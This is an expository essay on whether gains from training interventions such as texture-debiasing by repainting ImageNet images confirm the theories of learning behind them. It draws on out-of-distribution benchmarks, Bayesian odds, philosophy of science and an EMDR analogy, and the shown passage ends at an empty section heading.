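# Do successful training interventions confirm the theories of learning behind them?

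## Theories of learning, training interventions and out-of-distribution tests

Neural networks learn their behaviour from examples. A theory of learning is a claim about why trained networks behave as they do on data they were not trained on. Researchers often test such a theory with a training intervention, a deliberate change to the data, objective, architecture or optimizer. If the theory is that networks fail for some reason R, researchers design a method to remove R. When accuracy on new data rises, they take the rise as support for the theory. However, it is harder than it seems to tell whether the result reveals anything about R.

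*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) is a well-known example from image recognition. The researchers studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard image classifiers, after training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and had people and networks classify them. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a common CNN. The researchers proposed that relying on texture makes networks fragile, because noise, rain and snow easily distort texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable.

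To reduce the reliance on texture, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This left texture with almost no information about the label but mostly preserved shape. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose shape over texture 81% of the time. Another, trained on both repainted and original images, scored 69.3 on a summary measure of error across 15 kinds of image corruption, compared with 76.7 for the ordinary network. Neither network's training included those corruptions. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the lower error to the shape-based representation.

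### Training and testing a network

A network is a function made of many small units called neurons. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) defines a neuron as σ(w·x + b). It multiplies its inputs x by weights w, adds the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function σ. The outputs of one layer of neurons are the inputs of the next. Training means finding good values for the weights and constants, together written as θ.

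That requires a measure of error. A loss function ℓ compares the network's output f(x; θ) with the correct label y, and the average loss over the n training examples is

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ).

Gradient descent lowers this average in small steps. At each step the computer calculates the gradient ∇L(θ), the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights θ in the opposite direction, to θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the learning rate. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, a variant described in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), which takes less computation per step because it estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples.

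Statisticians call L(θ) the empirical risk, and training that only minimizes it is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). ERM is the usual baseline for new methods and is hard to beat. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) recounts that carefully tuned ERM matched or exceeded many specialized methods on DomainBed, a collection of image benchmarks.

But people train networks to use them on new examples. An in-distribution test measures accuracy on new examples from the same distribution as the training data, usually ones the researchers set aside before training. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples from a different distribution. The corrupted photographs were an OOD test for networks trained only on clean or repainted ones.

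### Two kinds of shift

Distributions can differ in the inputs or in how inputs relate to labels. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Pedestrians should still be labelled as pedestrians, but the brightness and contrast are unlike anything in the training set.

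Under correlation shift, a feature that was correlated with the label in training no longer is at test time. The standard toy example is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green ink. Colour strongly predicts the label in training, but the relation is reversed in the test set, so a network that learned to rely on colour does worse than chance.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, made the distinction measurable. They set aside the features that determine the label and look at the remaining features z, with density p(z) in training and q(z) in testing. Values of z that occur in only one of the two distributions contribute to what they call diversity shift:

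D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz.

Values that occur in both, but with different label frequencies, contribute to correlation shift:

D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz.

Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. Many authors treat "diversity shift" and "covariate shift" as synonyms, but under these formulas, a change only in how often familiar inputs appear is covariate shift and not diversity shift.

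The distinction matters for evidence because a gain on one kind of shift may not carry over to the other. Ye and colleagues compared 15 specialized algorithms with ERM and found that most could beat it on no more than one kind. On four datasets with mainly diversity shift, only three of the 15 ranked above ERM. So a prediction of better "OOD performance" is rather vague if it doesn't specify the shift. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) made a more specific prediction in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They derived that averaging the weights of several networks should help under diversity shift and fail under correlation shift, and it did fail on Colored MNIST, which tests correlation shift.

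### Why same-distribution bounds do not cover OOD results

Learning theory has long had theorems about performance on new data, called generalization bounds. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, restate a classic one from 1989. Suppose some rule in a given class labels everything correctly, and the learner sees m examples, where

m ≥ (C·d/ε) · log(1/(δε)).

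Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class that fits all the examples has an error rate of at most ε on further examples from the same distribution. C is a constant, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way.

The proof relies on the fact that if a rule errs often on the training distribution, a large enough sample from that distribution will almost certainly contain one of its errors. But if a rule errs only on inputs the training distribution never produces, even a very large sample will contain none of its errors, so the theorem gives no information about OOD tests. Even on the training distribution, the theorem is weak for modern networks, because d is usually far too large for the number of examples.

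Aaronson and colleagues illustrate this with a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red, and is then given a photograph where that pixel is yellow. One rule that fits the training data perfectly is "name the animal". Another is "name the animal if the pixel is red, and give the opposite answer if it is yellow". The two rules are about equally easy for a network to represent, but they give different answers for the new photograph. Nobody expects a real network to learn the second rule, but the classical theorems cannot explain why it doesn't.

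Later bounds do address shift. Work on domain adaptation adds a term for how well rules in the class can distinguish training inputs from test inputs. In the pixel example they can do so perfectly, so the term is at its maximum and the bound is useless. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) derives a bound with separate terms for a shift in inputs and a shift in labelling, and ways to estimate both from samples. Aaronson and colleagues prove their own theorem for rules that depend on only a few features. Such a rule carries over to any test distribution that matches the training distribution on the features used by the learned rule and the true one, even if the other features change. Each of these results needs an assumption about how the training and test distributions are related, and the training data alone cannot supply it.

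In one experiment in the same paper, in-distribution accuracy barely predicted out-of-distribution accuracy. The researchers trained linear models on Californian census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested them on Texans. A model using about 100 features scored 87.5% on held-out Californians and 86.8% on Texans. One using about 700 features scored 87.6% on held-out Californians but 77.3% on Texans.

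An OOD gain is strong evidence for a theory that predicted it only if the gain would have been unlikely had the theory been false. The gain can look like strong evidence because no general theorem promised it, ordinary accuracy did not predict it, and most specialized methods struggle to produce one. But it may still have been likely for reasons unrelated to the theory, and mundane causes are common. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) cites a series of advances in language modelling that their inventors had credited to new architectures. A later comparison traced them to better tuning of training settings.

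### Three claims in one result

The texture study, like many others, supports three claims to very different degrees:

- The method works. Training on repainted images reduces error on corrupted ones.
- The named mechanism is the reason. Error falls because the network relies more on shape.
- The general theory is true. CNNs trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture, and that bias explains their fragility.

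The claim that the method works has held up. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, reproduced the gain on 20 ImageNet classes with a smaller network. They then tested the mechanism by raising shape bias in another way, training networks on edge maps, which are line drawings extracted from the photographs that keep outlines and discard texture. They also repainted the edge maps and blended the results with ordinary photographs. Every network except the baseline had a second round of training that mixed in ordinary photographs.

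| Training images | Shape-based answers on 100 conflict images | Mean accuracy on corrupted images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 71.8% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 79.0% |

If shape bias protected networks, the edge-map network should have outperformed the one trained on repainted photographs, but it did slightly worse than the baseline. This may be because line drawings are so unlike photographs that they teach a useless sort of shape recognition. The last row is harder to explain, since the most robust network had less shape bias than the network trained on repainted photographs. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variety of styles improves robustness by acting as a strong form of data augmentation (training on altered copies of the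 data), and that shape bias is a byproduct. This explanation predicts the original gain just as well as the texture theory does, so the original gain could not be used to tell which was right.

The general theory is also disputed. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the cat-and-elephant pictures strengthened the texture cue by spreading it over the whole background, and that clicking on silhouette-like icons to answer may have nudged the human participants towards shape. The researchers instead suppressed one cue at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into small patches and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. They conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape.

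That comparison has its own weakness. By the researchers' own metrics, smoothing at nearly the same setting left about half of the texture signal, while shuffling left under a fifth of the shape signal. Part of the difference may therefore come from how strongly they suppressed each cue. The texture theory seems contested, but nobody disputes that repainting improves accuracy on corrupted images.

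Conversely, a correct theory may inspire a method that fails because it removes R badly or breaks something else in the process.

### Derivation and inspiration

How strongly a method's success supports a theory also depends on how the method was derived from it. A method is theory-derived if one can argue from the theory, with any further premises needed, to the method and its expected effect. For repainting, the argument goes roughly as follows. Networks rely on texture, and corruption spoils texture more than shape. Repainting makes texture useless for predicting the label, so a network trained on repainted images will rely on shape instead and lose less accuracy when the images are corrupted.

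Writing out the argument exposes an easily missed premise, that repainting changes nothing else that matters. The experiments with edge maps cast doubt on that premise. Writing out the argument also makes it easier to see results that don't fit. Geirhos and colleagues found that the network trained only on repainted images did worse than the ordinary one on blurred images. Blurring removes fine texture and leaves coarse outlines, so if the argument were right, the network should have done better. They suggested that paintings contain too much fine detail and that the network had come to depend on sharp edges. That may well be right, but it is a further assumption that they added after seeing the result.

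Many methods have a looser connection to theory. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), who are optimistic about theory, concede in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that practitioners found most of today's training methods by trial and error. The paper that introduced dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training, includes a long speculation about a parallel with sexual reproduction. Lipton and Steinhardt praise the paper for keeping this in a section marked "Motivation". Dropout's success is not evidence about the biology, because the biology did not imply that dropout would work.

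Even when a paper includes a theorem, its method may not be derived from it. Lipton and Steinhardt give the example of Adam, a widely used optimizer. Its inventors published it with a convergence theorem for convex problems, which are simpler than neural network training. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong, but Adam kept working because its performance had never depended on the theorem. Poor performance on neural networks wouldn't have counted against the theorem, which covered only convex problems, so good performance didn't support it.

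## What a successful intervention says about the theory behind it

When researchers do base a method on a theory, they derive the intervention from the theory's explanation of why networks fail. The intervention should change some property of the network, called the mediator, and that change should improve the outcome. In the texture study, the intervention was repainting, the mediator was reliance on shape, and the outcome was error on corrupted photographs.

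The outcome can improve even if any one of the links fails. The theory may be false, and the method may work for an unrelated reason. The derivation may be flawed, so that the theory never implied that the method would work. The intervention may fail to change the mediator as intended. Batch normalization, for example, is a technique for steadying the inputs to each layer of a network, but it kept its benefits when researchers added noise that made those inputs unsteady. The intervention may also change a mediator that has no effect on the outcome, as the edge-map experiments suggested for shape bias. Finally, the improvement may differ from the predicted one if the network got better at everything.

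So even if a true theory guarantees that the method will succeed, the method's success doesn't prove the theory. Thinking otherwise is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. A torch won't light if its battery is flat, but it also won't light if its bulb is broken. Its failure to light is still some evidence of a flat battery, and how strong that evidence is depends on how often bulbs break.

### The odds calculation

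Bayes' rule makes this exact. Write P(S | T) for the probability of success S if the theory T is true, and P(S | not-T) for the probability of success if T is false. Then

P(T | S) / P(not-T | S) = [P(T) / P(not-T)] × [P(S | T) / P(S | not-T)].

The left side is the odds of the theory after the result. The right side is the odds before the result multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) sets out the standard Bayesian definition, under which evidence supports a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability. That definition is very easy to meet, because a success supports a theory whenever the likelihood ratio is even slightly above 1.

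Suppose researchers give a theory a probability of 0.2, or odds of 0.25. They think the method would succeed with probability 0.8 if the theory were true and 0.5 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so success raises the odds to 0.4 and the probability to about 0.29. For failure, the ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which would lower the probability to about 0.09.

The 0.5 does most of the damage here, and it is the number researchers are least likely to write down. It is an average over everything that could be true instead of the theory:

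P(S | not-T) = Σᵢ P(Rᵢ | not-T) · P(S | Rᵢ),

where the Rᵢ are the rival explanations, including the possibility that the method does nothing. Say that, if the theory is false, there is a 50% chance that the method acts as data augmentation, which would produce a gain with probability 0.8. There is a 20% chance that it merely received more careful tuning than the baseline, which would produce one with probability 0.5. Otherwise it does nothing and produces no gain. The average is then 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.5. A researcher who hasn't thought of data augmentation will put the figure far too low and come away far too confident.

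Suppose the researchers then look inside the successful networks and find the change in the mediator that the theory predicted. Before looking, they gave this change a probability of 0.9 if the theory was true and 0.1 if it was false, given that the method had succeeded. The new likelihood ratio is 9, which raises the odds from 0.4 to 3.6 and the probability to about 0.78. The probabilities have to be conditional on success because the two results aren't independent. Networks that improved may be more likely to show the mediator change, whatever made them improve.

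That 0.1 is also easy to get wrong. Repainting destroys the link between texture and label, so almost anyone would expect the resulting network to rely more on shape, even someone who thinks shape has nothing to do with robustness. If the figure were 0.8 instead, finding the mediator change would have raised the theory's probability only from 0.29 to 0.31.

### Selection among variants

Researchers seldom try a method once. They try several versions, with several settings each, and publish what worked. Suppose that each version has a 10% chance of showing a gain by luck alone. With ten independent tries, the chance of at least one lucky gain is

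1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

If the researchers had committed to a single version, with a 0.8 chance of success under the theory and 0.1 otherwise, success would have raised the theory's probability from 0.2 to 0.67. With ten independent tries, the chance of at least one success is about 0.65 even if the theory is false. That chance can't exceed 1 if the theory is true, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.65 ≈ 1.5, and success raises the theory's probability to 0.28 at most. A reader who sees only the successful version will still arrive at 0.67. Real variants share data and code, so their lucky gains tend to coincide and the chance of at least one is lower than 0.65, but ten is a modest number of tries, and more would raise that chance.

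The usual remedy is to choose the version on one set of data and report its accuracy on another. In out-of-distribution work, it isn't obvious which data to use for the choice. Choosing on the shifted test data gives the method information it wouldn't have in use, and choosing on in-distribution data may favour the wrong network. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced DomainBed, argues that an algorithm is incomplete without a stated rule for choosing among its versions.

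Choosing settings on a separate set of data doesn't help much if the set contains too few of the examples that matter. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for correcting networks that rely on spurious correlations, using average accuracy across groups to pick settings. Some groups were so small that a long search could find a network that classified a group's only two examples correctly by chance. Accuracy on the selection data overestimated accuracy on the test data for every method, and for a dataset of celebrity faces, the setting chosen this way was clearly not the best on the test data.

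### The assumptions that come with a theory

Affirming the consequent is invalid, but its mirror image looks safe: if the theory implies success and the method fails, the theory is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem showed in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) why this doesn't work either. No theory implies an experimental result by itself. The implication has the form

(T and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) implies S,

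where the Aᵢ are auxiliary assumptions. A failure shows only that something in the bracket is false.

Duhem's example was a measurement by Léon Foucault, who found in 1850 that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Newton's theory of light as particles had predicted the opposite. Duhem argued that the result counted against the assumptions of Newtonian optics as a whole, so a physicist could keep the idea that light is made of particles and change something else. He added that refuting the particle theory would not establish the wave theory, since nobody can be sure of having listed every possible theory.

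In machine learning, predicting from a theory that a training method will work requires unusually many additional assumptions. These include that the code has no bugs, that the learning rate suits the new method as well as the old one, that the method changes the mediator enough to matter, and that it does no harm elsewhere. Any of these could be false, so a failed method is often weak evidence against its theory.

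Success has the same problem, though people notice it less. A good result supports the package of theory and auxiliary assumptions, but that support may belong entirely to one of the assumptions. For example, one package combines the claim that shape bias protects networks with the assumption that varied painting styles act as data augmentation. This package predicts that repainting will help, but the augmentation assumption predicts that on its own. The result can therefore confirm the package without adding any support for the claim about shape.

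Duhem's point seems to let anyone rescue any theory by blaming an assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karl Popper objected to rescues that nobody can test independently of the failure they explain, which is a reasonable standard. Geirhos and colleagues blamed the fine detail in paintings for their poor result on blurred images, and anyone can test this by repainting the photographs in smoother styles. If the problem with blur goes away, the rescue is justified. Until then, the need for a rescue should count against the theory.

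### What manipulation establishes

Ian Hacking argued in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that the best reason to believe in an unobservable entity is the ability to use it as a tool. He described physicists who searched for free quarks by spraying a small niobium ball with electrons or positrons to change its electric charge. Hacking concluded that if physicists can spray electrons and positrons, those particles are real. But he distinguished believing in an entity from believing a theory about it. Physicists who disagree about the correct theory of the electron can work together on the same apparatus because they agree on some basic facts about what electrons do.

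Applied to networks, the argument supports a weaker claim than that the theory is true. If researchers could turn shape bias up and down at will and use it to produce other effects, they would have good reason to treat it as a real property of networks and not just a score on a test. They could still disagree about why networks acquire it. Most successful interventions don't establish even that much, because it is unclear whether the mediator produced the effect. Researchers know that they changed the training data, but not whether they changed the error rate by changing shape bias.

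In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward holds that X causes Y if some ideal intervention on X would change Y. An ideal intervention sets the value of X and overrides X's usual causes. It affects Y only through X and is uncorrelated with other causes of Y.

Here X is the training method and Y is the error on corrupted images. The researchers choose the method themselves, and if they hold the tuning budget and everything else fixed, they come close to an ideal intervention. So a well-run comparison establishes that the method lowers the error.

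Now let X be shape bias. Repainting is then the intervention on X, and it must affect the error only through shape bias. It fails this condition because it also makes the training images much more varied. Philosophers call such an intervention fat-handed, because it changes several things at once. Nearly all training interventions are fat-handed to some degree, since any change to the data or the objective alters an enormous number of weights.

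Even clean evidence that an intervention worked through its proposed mediator would not establish the theory behind it. Aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. Similarly, more shape bias could make networks more robust even if a shortage of it wasn't why ordinary networks were fragile. A theory of learning also covers many architectures, datasets and sizes, while one experiment establishes a causal relation in one setting. Woodward treats this as a matter of degree, since some causal relations hold under a wider range of changes than others. Repeating an intervention on very different networks therefore shows more about how widely the relation holds than repeating it with new random seeds.

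### Tests that raise the likelihood ratio

Several kinds of test improve on a single before-and-after comparison by checking for results that the theory makes likely and its rivals make unlikely.

- Measure the mediator. If it didn't move, the theory's explanation of the gain is wrong, whatever the accuracy did. If it did move, the value of the finding depends on whether the rivals predicted that as well.
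- Block the mediator. Researchers apply the intervention but hold the mediator at its old value, and the theory predicts that the gain will shrink or vanish. A gain that survives is strong evidence against the theory. A gain that vanishes is somewhat weaker evidence for it, because the blocking may have damaged the network in other ways.
- Produce the effect without the mediator. If some other change gives the same gain and leaves the mediator alone, the mediator isn't necessary. There could be two routes to the same gain, so this doesn't refute the theory, but it gives a rival something to stand on. The edge maps were the reverse of this test: they produced the mediator without the effect.
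- Add a placebo condition. Networks have no expectations to satisfy, so here the placebo's job is to match side effects such as extra variety, extra computation and extra tuning. For repainting, one might recolour the photographs at random, which changes them a great deal but leaves their texture readable.
- Vary the dose. A larger change in the mediator should bring a larger gain, at least up to some point. Shape bias failed this test in the experiments by Mummadi and colleagues, where the most robust network had less of it than the runner-up.
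- Set the theory against a named rival. The most useful experiment is one where the two predict different results. If the theory gives a result a probability of 0.8 and the rival gives it 0.1, the result favours the theory over that rival by eight to one. As Duhem would point out, it may do nothing to separate the theory from a rival that nobody has thought of.

### Eye-movement therapy

Psychotherapy researchers have argued for decades over such tests of eye movement desensitization and reprocessing (EMDR), a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. The patient recalls a traumatic event while their eyes follow the therapist's moving fingers. Francine Shapiro introduced EMDR in 1989, and it gained recognition as an evidence-based treatment after a series of favourable trials.

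Those trials tested the whole package, including having patients revisit the memory, which is the core of older exposure therapies. Rosen, van der Does and colleagues (2024), in *EMDR, RCTs, and the Proliferation of Trademarked Acronyms*, repeat a thought experiment that two of them first published in 2003. A therapist uses relaxation, coping skills and driving practice to treat people who are afraid of driving, and also has them wear a large purple hat with magnets in it. The patients improve. A trial comparing this "purple hat therapy" with no treatment would show that it works, and its inventor could credit the magnets for the improvement.

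The obvious test is to leave out the eye movements. Devilly, Spence and Rapee randomly assigned 51 war veterans to two sessions of EMDR, the same procedure without eye movements, or standard psychiatric support. Symptoms fell in all three groups, with no significant differences between them, but with about 17 people per group, the trial could detect only a large difference. Davidson and Parker (2001), in *Eye movement desensitization and reprocessing (EMDR)*, pooled the trials available to them and also concluded that the eye movements added nothing and seemed unnecessary.

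Lee and Cuijpers suspected that the earlier analysis had missed a real effect. In *A meta-analysis of the contribution of eye movements in processing emotional memories* (2013), they pooled 15 clinical trials of EMDR with and without eye movements and found an advantage of 0.41 standard deviations for EMDR with them. In 11 laboratory studies, where people thought of a distressing memory with or without eye movements, the advantage was 0.74. Devilly and two others criticized the analysis in print, and Lee and Cuijpers replied in *What does the data say about the importance of eye movement* (2015) that the critique was full of inaccuracies.

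The poor quality of many trials makes it hard to settle the matter by pooling their results. *The Effectiveness of Eye Movement Desensitization for Post-traumatic Stress Disorder in Indonesia* notes that most of the trials in the 2013 analysis were poor, with problems such as mishandled missing data. Cuijpers later led a broader review, *Eye movement desensitization and reprocessing for mental health problems* (2020), which judged only four of 27 studies to have a low risk of bias. EMDR did better than other therapies overall, but not in the studies with a low risk of bias.

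A larger trial of 139 patients used a better placebo. One group followed the therapist's moving hand, another stared at a still hand, and a third had exposure alone. Both hand groups improved equally, and more than the exposure group. So something besides exposure seemed to help, and it didn't seem to be eye movement.

One candidate is the working memory theory, which holds that a demanding task leaves less mental capacity for the memory, making it less vivid. Van Veen, Kang and van Schie, in *On EMDR*, measured this demand directly and found that moving the eyes was more demanding than holding them still, and that both were more demanding than closing them. This is awkward for the theory, because moving the eyes brought no more benefit in the trial than holding them still. Van Veen and colleagues suggest that the length of treatment, the patients or the measures of success may explain the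 mismatch. All of these explanations involve auxiliary assumptions of the kind Duhem described.

Other studies produced the effect without the eye movements. *The effects of eye movements and alternative dual tasks* pooled 15 laboratory studies with 942 participants and found that other demanding tasks made memories less vivid and less emotional to about the same degree, although eye movements had a small advantage on vividness. The evidence seems to favour a general effect of distraction over anything special about the eyes, but it is not conclusive. Rosen and colleagues also complain that when a trial finds no benefit, defenders say that the therapists didn't follow the protocol. This is sometimes true, but defenders could say it about any trial that finds no benefit.

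Machine learning researchers can test the effect of one ingredient more easily than researchers who study people, because they can train dozens of networks without it and don't lose participants partway through.

### When ordinary accuracy explains the gain

A method may improve results on shifted data only because it made the network better in general, and this rival explanation applies to almost every gain reported in OOD research.

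Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. Among the 78 networks with ordinary training, accuracy on the standard test set almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a new test set whose makers had followed the original collection procedure. Taori and colleagues therefore proposed to subtract the expected part. If β(x) is the OOD accuracy that ordinary networks reach when their standard accuracy is x, the effective robustness of a network f is

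ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)).

By this measure, most of the techniques for improving robustness did not help with natural shifts, meaning new photographs rather than digitally altered ones. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, but even this achieved an effective robustness of only about two percentage points at best on the new test sets.

A positive ρ isn't enough either. Some networks were trained on images that an algorithm had altered to fool them. On a test of whether predictions stay correct across neighbouring video frames, these networks exceeded the expected accuracy by 6.7 points on average. But the training also reduced their general accuracy so much that ResNet-50s trained this way scored 8.5 points lower on the same test than those trained without the altered images.

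In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in satellite images, wildlife photographs and other data, using more than 3,000 trained models. After a standard rescaling of both accuracies, the models fell close to a straight line, even though they ranged from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks. Changing the settings, training for longer or adding more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it. We should therefore expect an OOD gain from any change that helps at all, including changes with no theory behind them, which means that P(S | not-T) in the odds calculation is high.

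Language models show something similar. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions from six datasets, presented in 24 different ways, with changes such as rewording and stray characters. A model's accuracy on a dataset explained 92.4% of the variance in how consistently it answered. Some of this is arithmetic, since a model that is nearly always right must be nearly always consistent, but the models were far more consistent than they would have been if their errors were independent. There were exceptions, such as two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss that differed by one point in accuracy on a set of yes/no questions, although the larger was consistent on 78% of them and the smaller on 56%.

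The line relating a language model's loss on one body of text to its loss on another seems to depend mostly on the model's data. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that changing the pretraining data changed this relation, while model size, optimizer settings and even a switch to a very different architecture made little difference. So an architecture that lowers loss on unfamiliar text probably does so by lowering loss in general, without changing the relation.

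The pattern has exceptions, some of which Miller and colleagues found themselves. In Camelyon17, models learn to spot tumours in tissue images and are tested on images from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% on the new hospital. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked at the same data more closely in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They retrained the last layer of each network for different lengths of time, and added a method that pushes copies of a classifier to rely on different features. Within many of the networks, the versions with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse on the new hospital. They also found inverse patterns on four of five other datasets. They argue that earlier studies missed these cases by sampling too narrow a range of models, and that selecting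 models by in-distribution accuracy will discard those with the best out-of-distribution accuracy.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified one set of conditions that reverses the positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a misleading clue to the label. With correct labels, the two accuracies rose together. When they corrupted half of the labels and trained until the networks had memorized every label, the correlation turned negative. It stayed positive when they stopped training earlier. In a simpler linear model with wrong labels, more training data lowered OOD accuracy even as in-distribution accuracy rose.

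A positive correlation across a whole test set can also hide a negative one within part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to find abnormalities in chest X-rays and tested them on images from a hospital system they had not seen. Across all the test images, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86. The researchers then searched for a subset with a negative correlation and found one of −0.60 in a subset containing 77% of the images. A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, but they checked the subset on models they had kept out of the search, and the correlation in random subsets stayed strongly positive. The size of such subsets varied a lot between datasets. On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings,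 cartoons and sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained 6% of the images.

These exceptions can test a theory about spurious correlations. If relying on a spurious feature raises in-distribution accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy, then a method that removes the reliance should raise OOD accuracy while in-distribution accuracy stays level or falls. We wouldn't expect this pattern if the method only improved the model generally. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that accuracy on the line disappears whenever a shift exposes reliance on spurious features. They checked the leading OOD datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. On those datasets, a method for removing spurious correlations can raise OOD accuracy even if it removes none of them, and may fail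 to raise it even if it works as intended.

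## Why predictions made in advance may count for more

A training method can succeed for many reasons unrelated to the theory behind it. One common safeguard is to give a theory more credit for a result it predicted than for one it was adjusted to fit. Philosophers call this predictivism and have argued about it since the nineteenth century.

William Whewell, an English philosopher and historian of science, thought that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance, so a theory that did so must be true. John Stuart Mill thought this was naive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that such predictions were well suited "to impress the ignorant vulgar", but that scientific thinkers should not make much of them. Those who side with Mill hold that support depends on the logical relation between theory and evidence, regardless of which came first.

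*Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* (Mayo, 1996) uses the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center in New York to show that both positions have some intuitive appeal. Nineteen callers claimed responsibility within a day, but their claims carried little weight because the news had already reported the explosion. Investigators also found an identification number on a mangled piece of truck, which led them to the man who had rented the truck. The number was good evidence even though they had it before they had a suspect.

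John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that predictions made in advance seem to count for more because the people who make them usually have some other reason to believe their hypothesis. A hypothesis built to fit the data may have nothing else in its favour. On his view the extra support comes from that other reason, so a mere guess gains nothing from having come first. If he was right, we should ask not only when researchers wrote down a theory of learning, but also what evidence they had for it before they tested the method.

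Karl Popper held that a confirmation should count only if the prediction was risky, meaning that without the theory we would have expected a result that contradicted it. In the odds calculation, that is a result with a low P(S | not-T), although Popper denied that evidence could make a theory probable. Imre Lakatos extended the idea from single theories to research programmes. Researchers in a programme keep a "hard core" of claims and may respond to a failure by revising the "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions around it. But the revisions should also predict new facts, and the programme is progressive if some of those predictions come true.

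### Three kinds of novelty

Philosophers distinguish several senses in which a result can be novel:

- Temporal novelty. Nobody knew the result when the theorist proposed the theory. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used gaps in his table of the elements to describe three elements that nobody had found. Chemists discovered the first, gallium, within a few years.
- Use-novelty. The theorist didn't use the result to build the theory, whether or not anyone knew it. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newtonian physics allows. On the usual account, Einstein did not build general relativity to fit this, so the shift was use-novel evidence for his theory.
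- Comparative novelty. The best rival theory does not predict the result. Alan Musgrave proposed this definition in 1974. Mercury's orbit meets it too, because Newton's theory gets the orbit wrong. The precession of the equinoxes, which comes from a slow wobble of the Earth's axis, does not, because both theories predict it.

Few philosophers still defend temporal novelty, since it is hard to see why it should matter when a result became known. Musgrave objected that use-novelty made support depend on how a scientist reached a theory. If one scientist used a result to reach a theory and another reached the same theory without it, the result would support the second scientist's theory more than the first's.

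Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, finds a similar oddity in Musgrave's own definition. It implies that the equinoxes stopped supporting Newton's theory once Einstein's theory explained them equally well, even though nothing about Newton's theory or the equinoxes had changed. Worrall answers that the equinoxes support both theories and therefore give no reason to prefer either. On this view, comparative novelty affects which theory a result favours, not whether the result supports a theory at all. But when researchers already have a plausible rival, such as data augmentation, they mostly want to know which one the result favours.

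Most predictivists now defend a weak form of the view, on which prediction matters because it is a sign of something else, but they disagree about what. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, suggest that prediction can be a sign of different things in different kinds of inference, which seems right given how much the main accounts differ.

### What a run of correct predictions shows

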